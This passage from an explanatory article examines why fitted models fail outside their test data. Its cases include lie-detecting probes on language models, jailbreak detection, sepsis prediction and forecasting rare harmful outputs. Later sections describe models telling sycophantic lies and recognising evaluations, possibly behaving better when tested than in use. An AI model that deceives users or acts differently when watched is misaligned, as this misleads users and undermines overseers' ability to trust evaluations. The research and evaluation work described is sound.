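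The researchers then trained larger networks to predict the next character in Java code. Compressed versions of these networks matched the originals' predictions less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest for characters that repeated a name from earlier in the code. Compressing a single component reduced the match rate on such names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in the other languages. But deeper nesting within Java produced no visible gap, perhaps because the surrounding code also helps predict the next bracket.

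Friedman and colleagues suggest that compression keeps the features that vary most in the fitting data and loses weaker ones that matter on other data. If a direction accounts for 1 percent of the variance in the training strings, dropping it preserves the other 99 percent, even if the network depends on that direction for deeply nested strings. Fitting the compression to more varied data might help, but a feature can still account for little of the variance when the data include it.

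### Probes for truth, lies and harmful intent

With a probe, the researcher starts from a property, such as whether a statement is true, and looks for it in the network's activity. Most probes are linear classifiers:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations in one layer, w and b are weights and a constant fitted to labelled examples, and σ is a function that converts the result into a probability p. The usual score is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random example with the property above a random example without it. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and below 0.5 the ranking tends to be backwards.

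Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, fitted probes to the activity of Llama-3.3-70B, a language model from Meta, as it processed true and false statements. The statements covered definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. Each probe scored above 0.95 on held-out statements of the kind it was fitted to and generalised well to the other four kinds.

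The probes scored only about 0.55 on two kinds of lying. In the first, the model changed its answer to a science question to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the second, the model was instructed to pretend to be dishonest, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because the user would expect false ones. With these reversed labels, a probe that tracked factual truth would score near 0 and one that tracked the user's expectation would score near 1, so a score of 0.55 fits neither.

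A probe fitted to all the kinds of data together did about as well on each as the best individual probes. So one direction worked for all of them, but the narrower datasets had not been enough to identify it. However, every kind of data had contributed to the fit, so the combined probe's results came only from held-out tests. *Latent Undertow* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which each probe was fitted to all but one of 29 datasets and tested on the one left out. The best type of probe had an average AUC of 0.918, compared with 0.998 in held-out tests, which means the chance of ranking a pair of examples wrongly rose from 0.2 to 8.2 percent.

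Ying and colleagues could account for almost all the variation in how well their probes transferred. For a probe with weights w_A from one domain and a probe with weights w_B from another, they calculated

similarity = w_AᵀΣw_B / √(w_AᵀΣw_A · w_BᵀΣw_B)

where Σ is the covariance of the network's activity on the test data. This is simply the correlation between the scores that the two probes give to the test examples. It predicted the AUC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine between the weights. The two measures can differ greatly when activity varies mostly along a few directions. Suppose activity has a variance of 100 in one direction and 0.01 in another, and two probes have weights of (1, 10) and (1, −10). Their cosine is −0.98, so they look like opposites, but their scores correlate at +0.98.

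The measure is more useful for explaining a failure than for predicting one, because it requires a probe fitted to the new domain, and therefore labelled examples from that domain. A researcher who has those examples could test the old probe on them directly.

Further training can also change the network itself. When Ying and colleagues tested truth probes on lies told to please a user, the AUC was 0.74 in the original Llama-70B and 0.62 in the version trained as a chat assistant.

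Even perfect transfer can be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes fitted to a small language model's lies about one subject (geography, science or history) detected lies about the other two with an AUC of 1.000. But all the lies followed the same template, which *Rift* acknowledges the probes may have learned. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies and deception, which differed mainly in their training data. One of them, fitted to factual statements on their own, can perform poorly when the statements appear in a chat.

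*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) notes that a probe can be nearly perfect on the kind of data it was fitted to and worse than chance on other data. It describes a benchmark of 72,863 lies and honest answers, including one dataset that depends on what the model knows. Of the probes evaluated, the only one that detected the lies in that dataset was fitted to the benchmark itself. Probes for a writer's language proficiency also generalized poorly in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026). They did 37.9 percent worse on other collections of learners' writing, apparently because they had picked up on language and topic.

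A more convincing success came in 2025, when Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind fitted linear probes to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised by "jailbreaks" (wording designed to get round a model's safeguards). The probes were almost perfect on new datasets with new jailbreaks. The researchers had first removed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, which the probes might otherwise have used to tell them apart.

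A linear probe can fail on new combinations of familiar concepts even when every concept appears in its fitting data. Suppose a network uses two dimensions of activity for three concepts. The first adds (1, 0), the second adds (0.8, 0.8) and the third adds (0, 1). A probe for the second concept that sums the two numbers and fires above 1.3 is right about each concept alone and about the second paired with either of the others. But the first and third together produce (1, 1), which is a stronger version of the second concept's pattern, so the probe fires wrongly. Any other linear probe that detects the second concept alone, and does not fire when no concept is present, makes the same mistake.

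*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) examines this kind of failure, which can arise when a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions. In one example, a method that searches for the few concepts that best reproduce the network's activity succeeded on a combination of concepts that was not in the fitting data.

### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for concepts without specifying them in advance. It learns a long list of directions, called features, and rebuilds each pattern of activity as a weighted sum of only a few of them. Researchers then label each feature based on the text that activates it most, often using a language model. They hoped that a probe built from a few such features would rely less on accidental patterns in its fitting data and so generalise better.

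So far, feature-based probes have mostly done worse than ordinary probes on data unlike their training data. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared the two on 113 datasets and tested eight tasks on altered data, such as text in another language, where the ordinary probes generally did better. Smith and colleagues found the same for harmful requests. Probes with about 20 features did well on held-out data but clearly worse on new jailbreaks.

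For example, a feature labeled "mentions of living rooms" identified English sentences containing the phrase with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the sentences were translated into French. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to French. The feature depended on the language in which the concept appeared, which its label did not mention. Removing features that seemed irrelevant to a task sometimes helped slightly, but not nearly enough to make up the loss.

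Other labels were wrong even on familiar data. A feature that identified places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989 had the automatic label "names of researchers and scientific authors". Another feature distinguished ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's text more often ended with a full stop and human text with a space. Features are useful for finding such flaws in a dataset, although ordinary probes can reveal them too.

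*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) also found that transfer varied, in tests of how well single features and linear probes detect whether a question is answerable. On questions about short passages, which were used to choose the features and fit the probes, the best features were right about 80 percent of the time and the linear probes about 90 percent. Both also worked well on equations with missing values. On questions about celebrities, some features did well but the linear probe did badly, and on yes/no questions the features did badly. The search missed features suited to several of the other datasets because it used only the passage questions.

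A sparse autoencoder can also reconstruct a model's activity well without finding the right features. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial data from known features. Three of the four types of autoencoder they tried explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features.

### An explanation for one condition only

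One response to these failures is to choose a condition that matters and look for an explanation that works there, rather than everywhere. For an AI model, that might be situations in which deceiving a user would help it complete a task. A simple explanation that is accurate in those situations could be more useful than a vague account of everything the system does.

Bast, Fruengel and colleagues (2024), in *Network-neuron interactions underlying sensory responses of layer 5 pyramidal tract neurons*, took this approach with neurons in the part of a rat's cortex that processes touch from the whiskers. The condition was narrow: an experimenter moves one whisker of an anaesthetised rat. Each neuron receives thousands of inputs through synapses on its branches, but the researchers reduced its behaviour to

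P(spike) = f(Σᵢ a(dᵢ) · b(tᵢ) − c)

Each active synapse i contributes according to its distance dᵢ from the cell body and the time tᵢ since it was active. Synapses more than about 500 micrometres away contribute almost nothing. Excitatory synapses count positively and inhibitory ones negatively, with separate weights. The penalty c lowers the result if the neuron has just fired, and f converts the result into a probability.

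The best reduced model predicted whether the neuron would fire within 25 milliseconds of the touch with 96.7 percent accuracy. Across seven such models, the average was 90.9 percent and the lowest 85.0 percent. These figures measure agreement with detailed computer simulations of neurons, because nobody can yet record all of a neuron's inputs in a living rat. The match to real neurons is less close. Across nine whiskers, the reduced models' average response probabilities correlated at 0.77 with those recorded in rats.

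The narrow scope made the model simple enough to analyse. Analysing it indicated, for example, that the neurons' responses differed mainly because of their inputs, and much less because of their shapes or ion channels. By contrast, other researchers needed a seven-layer network to reproduce a detailed neuron model over a wide range of inputs. Bast and colleagues expect other conditions to need their own reduced models, perhaps with extra features. Their model cannot produce bursts of spikes, which are more common in awake rats. *High-frequency burst spiking in layer 5 thick-tufted pyramids* (de Kock, Pie and colleagues, 2021) links these bursts to exploratory touch.

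*An in silico framework for dissecting the mechanistic origins* (Meulemeester, Bast and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the detailed simulations could not predict bursts until the group added new data on where fibres from the thalamus connect to the neuron. A reduced model could therefore match its simulation perfectly while both were wrong about the rat, and only a comparison with recordings from the animal could reveal the error.

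### Knowing when the condition no longer holds

Anyone who relies on such a model has to know which changes take the system outside the stated condition. In "passive touch under anaesthesia", the rat is unconscious, it does not move its whiskers itself, and only one whisker moves. The reduced model works under this combination, but that doesn't show which of these its success depends on. To find out, experimenters would have to change them one at a time and test the model after each change.

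They would also have to measure the right variables. *Prediction of primary somatosensory neuron activity during active tactile exploration* reports that when animals actively explore with their whiskers, the bending of a whisker predicts the firing of the first neurons in the pathway, while its angle does not. Someone who monitored only the angle could miss a change in bending. Whether the rat is moving its whiskers may also matter in the cortex. In *Local Neuronal Responses to Intracortical Microstimulation in Rats' Barrel Cortex*, electrical stimulation imitated a touch, and inhibition lasted longer after passive contacts than after active ones, though this was observed in only one session with one rat.

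An experimenter knows whether a laboratory rat is awake. It is much harder to tell whether an AI model is in a situation where deception would help it, because that depends on the task and on what the model can infer. A second probe might detect such situations, but it would need its own out-of-domain tests. Measuring how far new text differs from the fitting data might not be enough, because a single instruction can change whether the same statement counts as a lie.

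The reduced model returns a probability for any input, so its output alone does not show when it has failed. With an artificial network, though, a researcher can run the original alongside the reduced model and compare their outputs. Disagreement would reveal failures like those of Friedman and colleagues' compressed networks as they happened, but would not predict them. A lie detector is harder to check this way, because the researcher would need to know independently whether the model had lied.

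## Clinical and image classifiers that pass the same test and diverge in use

In the cases so far, researchers fitted a model to a system that already existed, such as a neuron or a language model. An image classifier or a medical risk score is itself the fitted model. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, such as retinal photographs with diagnoses, then test it on held-out examples from the same hospitals and cameras. A hospital that adopts the model has different patients, equipment and record-keeping habits.

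### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Training a neural network involves random choices, such as its starting weights and the order of the training examples. A number called the random seed determines these choices. Developers often treat the seed as unimportant because networks trained with different seeds get nearly the same score on held-out data.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, tested whether image classifiers that score alike on one test also perform alike on others. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, differing only in their random seed, to recognise objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. On held-out photographs, the networks' accuracy averaged 75.9 percent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On pixelated photographs, average accuracy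 fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large.

D'Amour and colleagues call this form of underdetermination underspecification. Here the seed determines which of the equally good fits the developer gets. It explains the spread in the scores on pixelated images, but not their low average. All 50 networks did badly, and if their scores followed a bell curve, even the best would have been right only about 25 percent of the time. The spread probably understates how many different functions fit the training data, since all 50 networks had the same design and training procedure.

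D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, again changing only the seed. The networks scored almost equally well on the ordinary test, but their scores varied more on photographs from a type of camera that was absent from the training data. Scores from a smaller test vary more by chance, and the new camera supplied only 287 test images, compared with 3,712 in the ordinary test. The researchers concluded, however, that the smaller sample probably could not explain the wider spread (p = 0.007).

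Chance explained most of the spread on ordinary tests. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, Jordan (2023) trained the same small image classifier 60,000 times with different seeds, and the best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the held-out test. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The quarter of the networks that did best on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so their lead came almost entirely from luck with particular images.

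A simple formula gives the spread that luck alone would produce. If a share εᵢ of the networks gets image i wrong, and errors on different images are independent, the variance of the score on n images is

(1/n²) Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For Jordan's classifier, the formula predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and the actual value was 0.149. The formula no longer held when the test images came from a different source than the training images. On those images, some networks really were better than others. Jordan's results strengthen D'Amour and colleagues' case because they suggest that networks can be almost exactly equal on familiar data and still differ on unfamiliar data.

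The same pattern has since appeared in speech recognition. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted an existing speech model six times using 460 hours of clear recordings of people reading aloud. Every run started from identical weights, so the random seed could affect little more than the order of the recordings and which units the training procedure temporarily switched off. The share of words the models got wrong varied by only 0.04 points on held-out recordings of the same kind, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice, a collection from a different source. The model with the best held-out score did worst on Common Voice, although with six models that could be a coincidence.

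On a second outside collection, the error rate for Black speakers, the group the models served worst, varied by 4.68 points between seeds. A study of one trained model would normally report only the uncertainty from the choice of test recordings, a range of 1.76 points. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* therefore recommends training with several seeds before claiming that one system is fairer than another. *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) makes a similar argument about medical imaging, using simulations to show how much more evidence researchers need when they account for variation between seeds.

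More varied training data reduced the problem. Ginjala and colleagues also varied how strongly the model compressed the audio, and compared the effect of compression with that of the seed. The seed had the larger effect in 23 of 30 comparisons with 460 hours of clear speech, but in only 6 with 960 hours that included more difficult recordings. More data alone may not help, since the seed's effect grew when the researchers increased the clear speech from 100 to 460 hours.

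### The Epic sepsis model at the University of Michigan

Changing the seed isolates one cause of divergence, whereas moving a model to another hospital changes several things at once. A well-documented example is Epic Systems' model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. More than half of American hospitals and health systems use Epic's electronic health records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic's sepsis prediction model*, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model.

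In 2021, a University of Michigan team that included Andrew Wong and Karandeep Singh published what it described as the first independent test of Epic's sepsis prediction model. The team applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the university's health system in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of these stays, or 7 percent. The model's AUC, the probability that it ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it, was 0.63. Epic's documents gave a range of 0.76 to 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

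At the hospital's alert threshold, the model flagged 18 percent of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67 percent. Only 12 percent of the flagged patients had sepsis. Clinicians often noticed sepsis without an alert, and 60 percent of the patients the model missed still received antibiotics in time. The alerts could have helped most with the 183 flagged patients who had sepsis and did not get timely antibiotics, about one in every 38 patients flagged.

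The Michigan researchers changed the definition of a correct prediction, so the fall in AUC cannot be attributed solely to moving the model to a new hospital. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model had therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores from after clinicians had acted. Singh considered Epic's definition imprecise and not the one that matters to patients, but did not call its analysis wrong.

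A model that learns from clinicians' actions can do well in a test and add little in use. University of Michigan Engineering's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) describes a later study in which the tool's first version did no better than chance when it used only data from before treatment or testing. The researchers suspected that some of its inputs reflected what doctors already believed. In the earlier example of a brain region that responds to faces, a model predicted the responses from the scenery that usually accompanied the faces. Blood test orders similarly accompany sepsis in the records, but they appear only after a doctor suspects something.

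Epic disputed the Michigan findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company said that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and had not done the tuning that should come before real use. It also said the model would probably have identified the 183 patients "who otherwise might have been missed". Epic cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, in which use of its system was associated with a 4 percent reduction in deaths among patients with sepsis.

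A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but it would have missed at least as many cases. It also could not have changed the AUC, which depends only on how the model ranks patients. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, note that the first version had fixed coefficients, so choosing a threshold could not improve its ranking. The Prisma result concerns deaths, which a hospital could reduce by responding faster to alerts even if the alerts were not very accurate. However, an association alone does not show that the system caused the reduction.

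Tests elsewhere suggest Michigan was not an exception. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* combined three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an average AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan IHPI, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

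### The revised model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* in Becker's Hospital Review, the company also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition of sepsis based on suspected infection and organ damage. The new version uses a large set of decision trees, and hospitals can refit it to their own records.

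Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the old and new versions of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 encounters at four health systems. All four had refitted the new version before the test. The new version ranked patients better at every site, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. Epic's own tests had given AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86.

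| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC of the revised model | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

One hospital cannot simply copy another's threshold. At a threshold of 37, the model caught 60 percent of cases at Emory. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to catch that many, so a threshold of 37 would have caught fewer there.

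The last row covers patients who developed sepsis within an hour of evaluation and before standard blood count results were available. Epic advises against using the model's scores at that stage, so Wong and colleagues excluded these patients. At Michigan, the threshold that catches 60 percent of the remaining cases therefore warns of only about 42 percent of all cases. Some of the excluded patients may have been so obviously ill that a warning would have added little.

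The model's measured performance also depends on what counts as one prediction. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes, but most studies give each patient a single score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, compared two methods on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals in Massachusetts, using the revised model without local refitting. The first method used the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis began or, for patients without sepsis, the highest score of the whole stay, and gave an AUC of 0.86. The second method tested every hour whether recent scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours, and gave an average AUC of 0.62. The number of false alerts per true alert rose from about 6 with the first method to 24 with the second.

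The second method is closer to a doctor's experience, since doctors have to decide whether to act on an alert without knowing when sepsis will begin. When Tuttle and colleagues also silenced alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC fell to 0.53. Patients who developed sepsis had often triggered an early false alert, and the silent period after it suppressed later alerts that would have been useful. All three calculations used the same model, patients and definition of sepsis.

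The revised model's AUC also varied with the definition of sepsis, from 0.85 to 0.94 when Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 encounters at the Mass General Brigham hospitals. Under Sepsis-3 it was 0.89, and it did not fall when they used only scores from before doctors ordered antibiotics or blood cultures. It fell to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first order for a lactate test, another early sign that a doctor suspects sepsis. The revised model therefore seems to depend less on clinicians' actions than the first version did, but may still depend on them somewhat.

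### When a test result carries over to a new mix of patients

Wong and colleagues found the lowest AUCs at the two sites made up only of a large specialist hospital, where cases were more complex and sepsis tended to start later. Dutta and colleagues found a similar difference within one health system. The AUC for predicting sepsis in the next eight hours was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. If hospitals differed only in their mix of patients, a hospital could use another's results to calculate how well the model would work on its own patients.

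Let x be a type of patient, p(x) the share of such patients in the test, q(x) their share in use, and e(x) the model's error rate on them. The error rate in use is

Σ q(x) e(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · e(x)

The right-hand side is an average over the test patients in which each patient counts q(x)/p(x) times. This is called reweighting. Suppose a model makes errors on 5 percent of ward patients and 30 percent of intensive-care patients. In a test where 95 percent of the patients are on wards, the overall error rate is

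0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 30% = 6.25%

A hospital where half the patients are in intensive care should expect an error rate of 0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 30% = 17.5%. This is almost three times the rate in the original test, even though the model is no worse at judging either type of patient. A researcher can get the same figure from the original test data by weighting each ward patient by 0.5/0.95 = 0.53 and each intensive-care patient by 0.5/0.05 = 10.

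Two models can also make different errors and get the same test score. Model A in the table is the one just described. Model B makes slightly more errors than model A on the wards and far fewer in intensive care.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error on ward patients | 5% | 5.5% |
| Error on intensive-care patients | 30% | 20.5% |
| Overall error, 95/5 test mix | 6.25% | 6.25% |
| Overall error, 50/50 mix in use | 17.5% | 13% |

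Networks trained with different seeds could differ in this way. A developer who reported errors separately for wards and intensive care would see the difference before deploying either model.

Reweighting makes the estimate less precise. In a test of 1,000 patients, only 50 would come from intensive care, yet their errors would account for 15 of the 17.5 points in the estimate. The estimate's standard error would be about 3.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for a test of 1,000 patients with the 50/50 mix. Errors that are rare in intensive care might not appear among those 50 patients.

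The formula also does not apply directly to an AUC, which is an average over pairs of patients. Under Sepsis-3, the revised model's AUC at Mass General Brigham was 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department and 0.92 for those the department sent home. The AUC for all patients was 0.89, but this also includes comparisons between the two groups, many of them easy because one patient was seriously ill and the other went home the same day. To calculate the AUC for a different mix of patients, a researcher has to weight both patients in every pair.

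### When reweighting fails

If the test had included no intensive-care patients, p(x) would be zero for that group and the weight q(x)/p(x) would be undefined. The test would show an error rate of 5 percent, but the true rate at the hospital with the 50/50 mix could be anywhere from 2.5 percent, if the model made no errors in intensive care, to 52.5 percent, if it was always wrong there. Testing more ward patients would not narrow that range. Statisticians say that positivity holds when every type of case that occurs in use has some chance of appearing in the test. Positivity failed for photographs from the new type of retinal camera, which the ordinary test did not include, and for patients whose sepsis began before the revised Epic model could give a usable score.

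Reweighting also fails if the relation between the input and the outcome changes. Suppose the new hospital orders blood tests at a different stage of illness, so a given record no longer implies the same risk as before, and the error rate on its wards is 15 percent instead of 5. The true overall error rate is then 22.5 percent, but reweighting the old test still gives 17.5 percent, and no one could detect the mistake from the old data alone.

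A change of this kind can come from a patient characteristic that the researcher left out of x. If intensive-care patients at the new hospital have more illnesses at once, the model's error rate for them may be higher than 30 percent even though its error rate for each combination of illnesses is the same as before. Including the number of illnesses in x would solve the problem but would also divide the test patients into smaller groups, some of which might be empty.

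Using the model can also change the relation. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and the Sepsis-3 criteria use those orders as evidence of infection, so the alert can increase its own chance of being scored as correct. Wong and colleagues collected their data while doctors were receiving alerts and acknowledge that this could have inflated the AUCs. They think the effect was limited because the rate of sepsis did not change after the new version replaced the old one.

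Some methods try to predict a classifier's accuracy on new, unlabeled data, for example from how confident its answers are. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared such methods and found that they failed on image collections in which a feature such as the background was strongly but misleadingly associated with the correct answer. They did much better when tested on one category of object at a time, which removed that association. Hospitals are likely to face the same problem, because doctors' orders and diagnoses are closely associated in their records.

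The more reliable alternative is to collect outcomes at the new hospital. Mass General Brigham and Tufts did this by running the model silently, recording its scores without showing them to doctors, so the scores could not influence treatment. But even a silent test depends on what the hospital records. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics, so if every doctor missed a case, a correct alert for that patient would be recorded as a false alarm.

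## Inferring a language model's behaviour in use from its behaviour in tests

A hospital can run a sepsis model silently on its own patients before relying on it. The developer of a general-purpose language model has a harder task, because users can type anything and often connect the model to tools the developer has never seen. Before release, developers test the model on suites of prompts, which are stimulus sets. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a suite typically contains hundreds or thousands of prompts, while models in use process billions a day.

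### What 3,000 tests without a failure show

Suppose a model fails on a share p of prompts, and a developer tests it on n prompts drawn independently from the same source. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves open at 95 percent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 3,000 tests, the bound is about 0.1 percent. If users send ten million queries a day, the bound allows up to about 10,000 failures a day. To be equally confident of no more than one failure a day on average, the developer would need about 30 million tests without a failure.

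The tests also have to be independent. If someone writes 3,000 prompts by filling in 30 templates, and the model treats every version of a template alike, the suite contains only 30 independent tests and the bound rises to 9.5 percent.

Even with perfect independence, the bound covers only prompts drawn from the same source as the tests. Suppose 2 percent of real use is of a kind that the suite doesn't include. The model could fail on all of it, so the bound on the overall rate becomes

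0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100% ≈ 2.1%

or 210,000 failures a day. Running three million tests instead of 3,000 would reduce the first term a thousandfold, but the total would still be 2 percent. A model that fails on every unfamiliar prompt is unlikely, of course. But a developer who assumes a lower rate for the untested 2 percent needs some other evidence for it.

### Forecasting failures too rare to appear in a test

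Recording only whether a prompt passed or failed discards useful information. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt that produces a refusal on one attempt may produce harmful instructions on another. Jones and colleagues measure a prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a single answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A prompt with an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost certainly pass a single test, but the probability shows how close it is to failing.

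Jones and colleagues forecast how the highest of these probabilities grows as the number of prompts increases. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. Borrowing an assumption from the statistics of extreme values, they take it that for large n

−log Q(n) = C · n^(−k)

and estimate C and k from the ten highest probabilities in the test. In the following example, −log Q(n) halves with every tenfold increase in n.

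| Share of prompts | Elicitation probability they exceed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million | Measured |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 | Forecast |

A developer who tried each of 1,000 prompts once would probably see no failures. The forecast is that the worst of 100,000 prompts would cause a failure about one time in ten.

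The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with up to 100,000 computer-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the average error was about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have been far off, although the probabilities were mostly tiny. The method underestimated the risk 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts instead of only the most dangerous ones.

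Most of these tests measured the chance of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation, rather than the chance of any useful answer. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a telltale keyword. In 75 percent of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time.

Many small risks can also add up. If each of 100,000 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, at least one harmful answer is almost certain.

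The method extrapolates to more prompts of the same kind, but not to other kinds. Jones and colleagues assume that the test prompts and the real ones come from the same distribution, and they did not study what happens when this is false. They note that attackers may adapt their prompts to a model and users may find new uses for a more capable one. The forecast therefore does not reduce the uncertainty about the untested 2 percent.

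### Close variants of an easy question

A test suite is useful only if the result for one prompt helps predict the results for similar prompts. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) checked this by giving 18 models *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that most people find easy, arranged in families of four close variants. One question shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter of each word.

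The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required them to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family of questions, their average fell to 85.8 percent. Each of the five still got at least one answer right in every family, so they failed because they were unreliable. Visual questions accounted for 73 percent of all the models' wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with those than with text questions.

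Some of the fall comes from requiring four correct answers instead of one. A model that is right 97 percent of the time, with errors at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89 percent of the time. The lower score therefore doesn't prove that the variants confused the models, but it is still more relevant to someone who plans to automate a task and can't check every answer.

Neither score estimates how often the models fail in ordinary use. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong in four tries, so the exam deliberately over-represents hard cases.

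### Being tested as a context

If a language model can recognise that it is being tested and responds differently as a result, an experimenter who uses only tests has held a relevant variable fixed. The problem resembles adaptation in neurons, whose responses also depend on the surroundings in which a stimulus appears.

Suppose a language model never misbehaves in conversations it classifies as tests and misbehaves in 1 percent of all others. If it classifies 90 percent of tests correctly, its measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.1 percent. If it misclassifies 5 percent of real conversations as tests, its rate in use is 0.95 percent, almost ten times as high.

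Recent models often raise the possibility that they are in a test. The UK's AI Security Institute, which examines models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96 percent of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

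Training a model on the situations it failed in may make the next round of similar tests less informative. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 on artificial scenarios very similar to some it had used to train the model. Over the later stages of training, the share of these scenarios in which the model said it was being tested rose from 20 to 80 percent.

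### Noticing a test and behaving differently because of it

The 96 percent figure does not show that Mythos 5.2 behaved differently in those cases. A model could produce text saying that it might be in a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, cheema (2026) calls this evaluation invariance. The post criticises Anthropic for reporting how often Mythos 5.2 recognises tests without estimating how much recognition changes its behaviour, or in which direction.

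Anthropic reported that in 43 percent of its audit transcripts, an AI judge connected signs of test awareness in the model's internal activity to a specific choice the model made. For three earlier models, the figures were 32 to 36 percent. But these choices might have been better or worse than the ones the models would otherwise have made. The judgements also rely on reading internal activity, and probes of such activity can fail outside the data they were fitted to.

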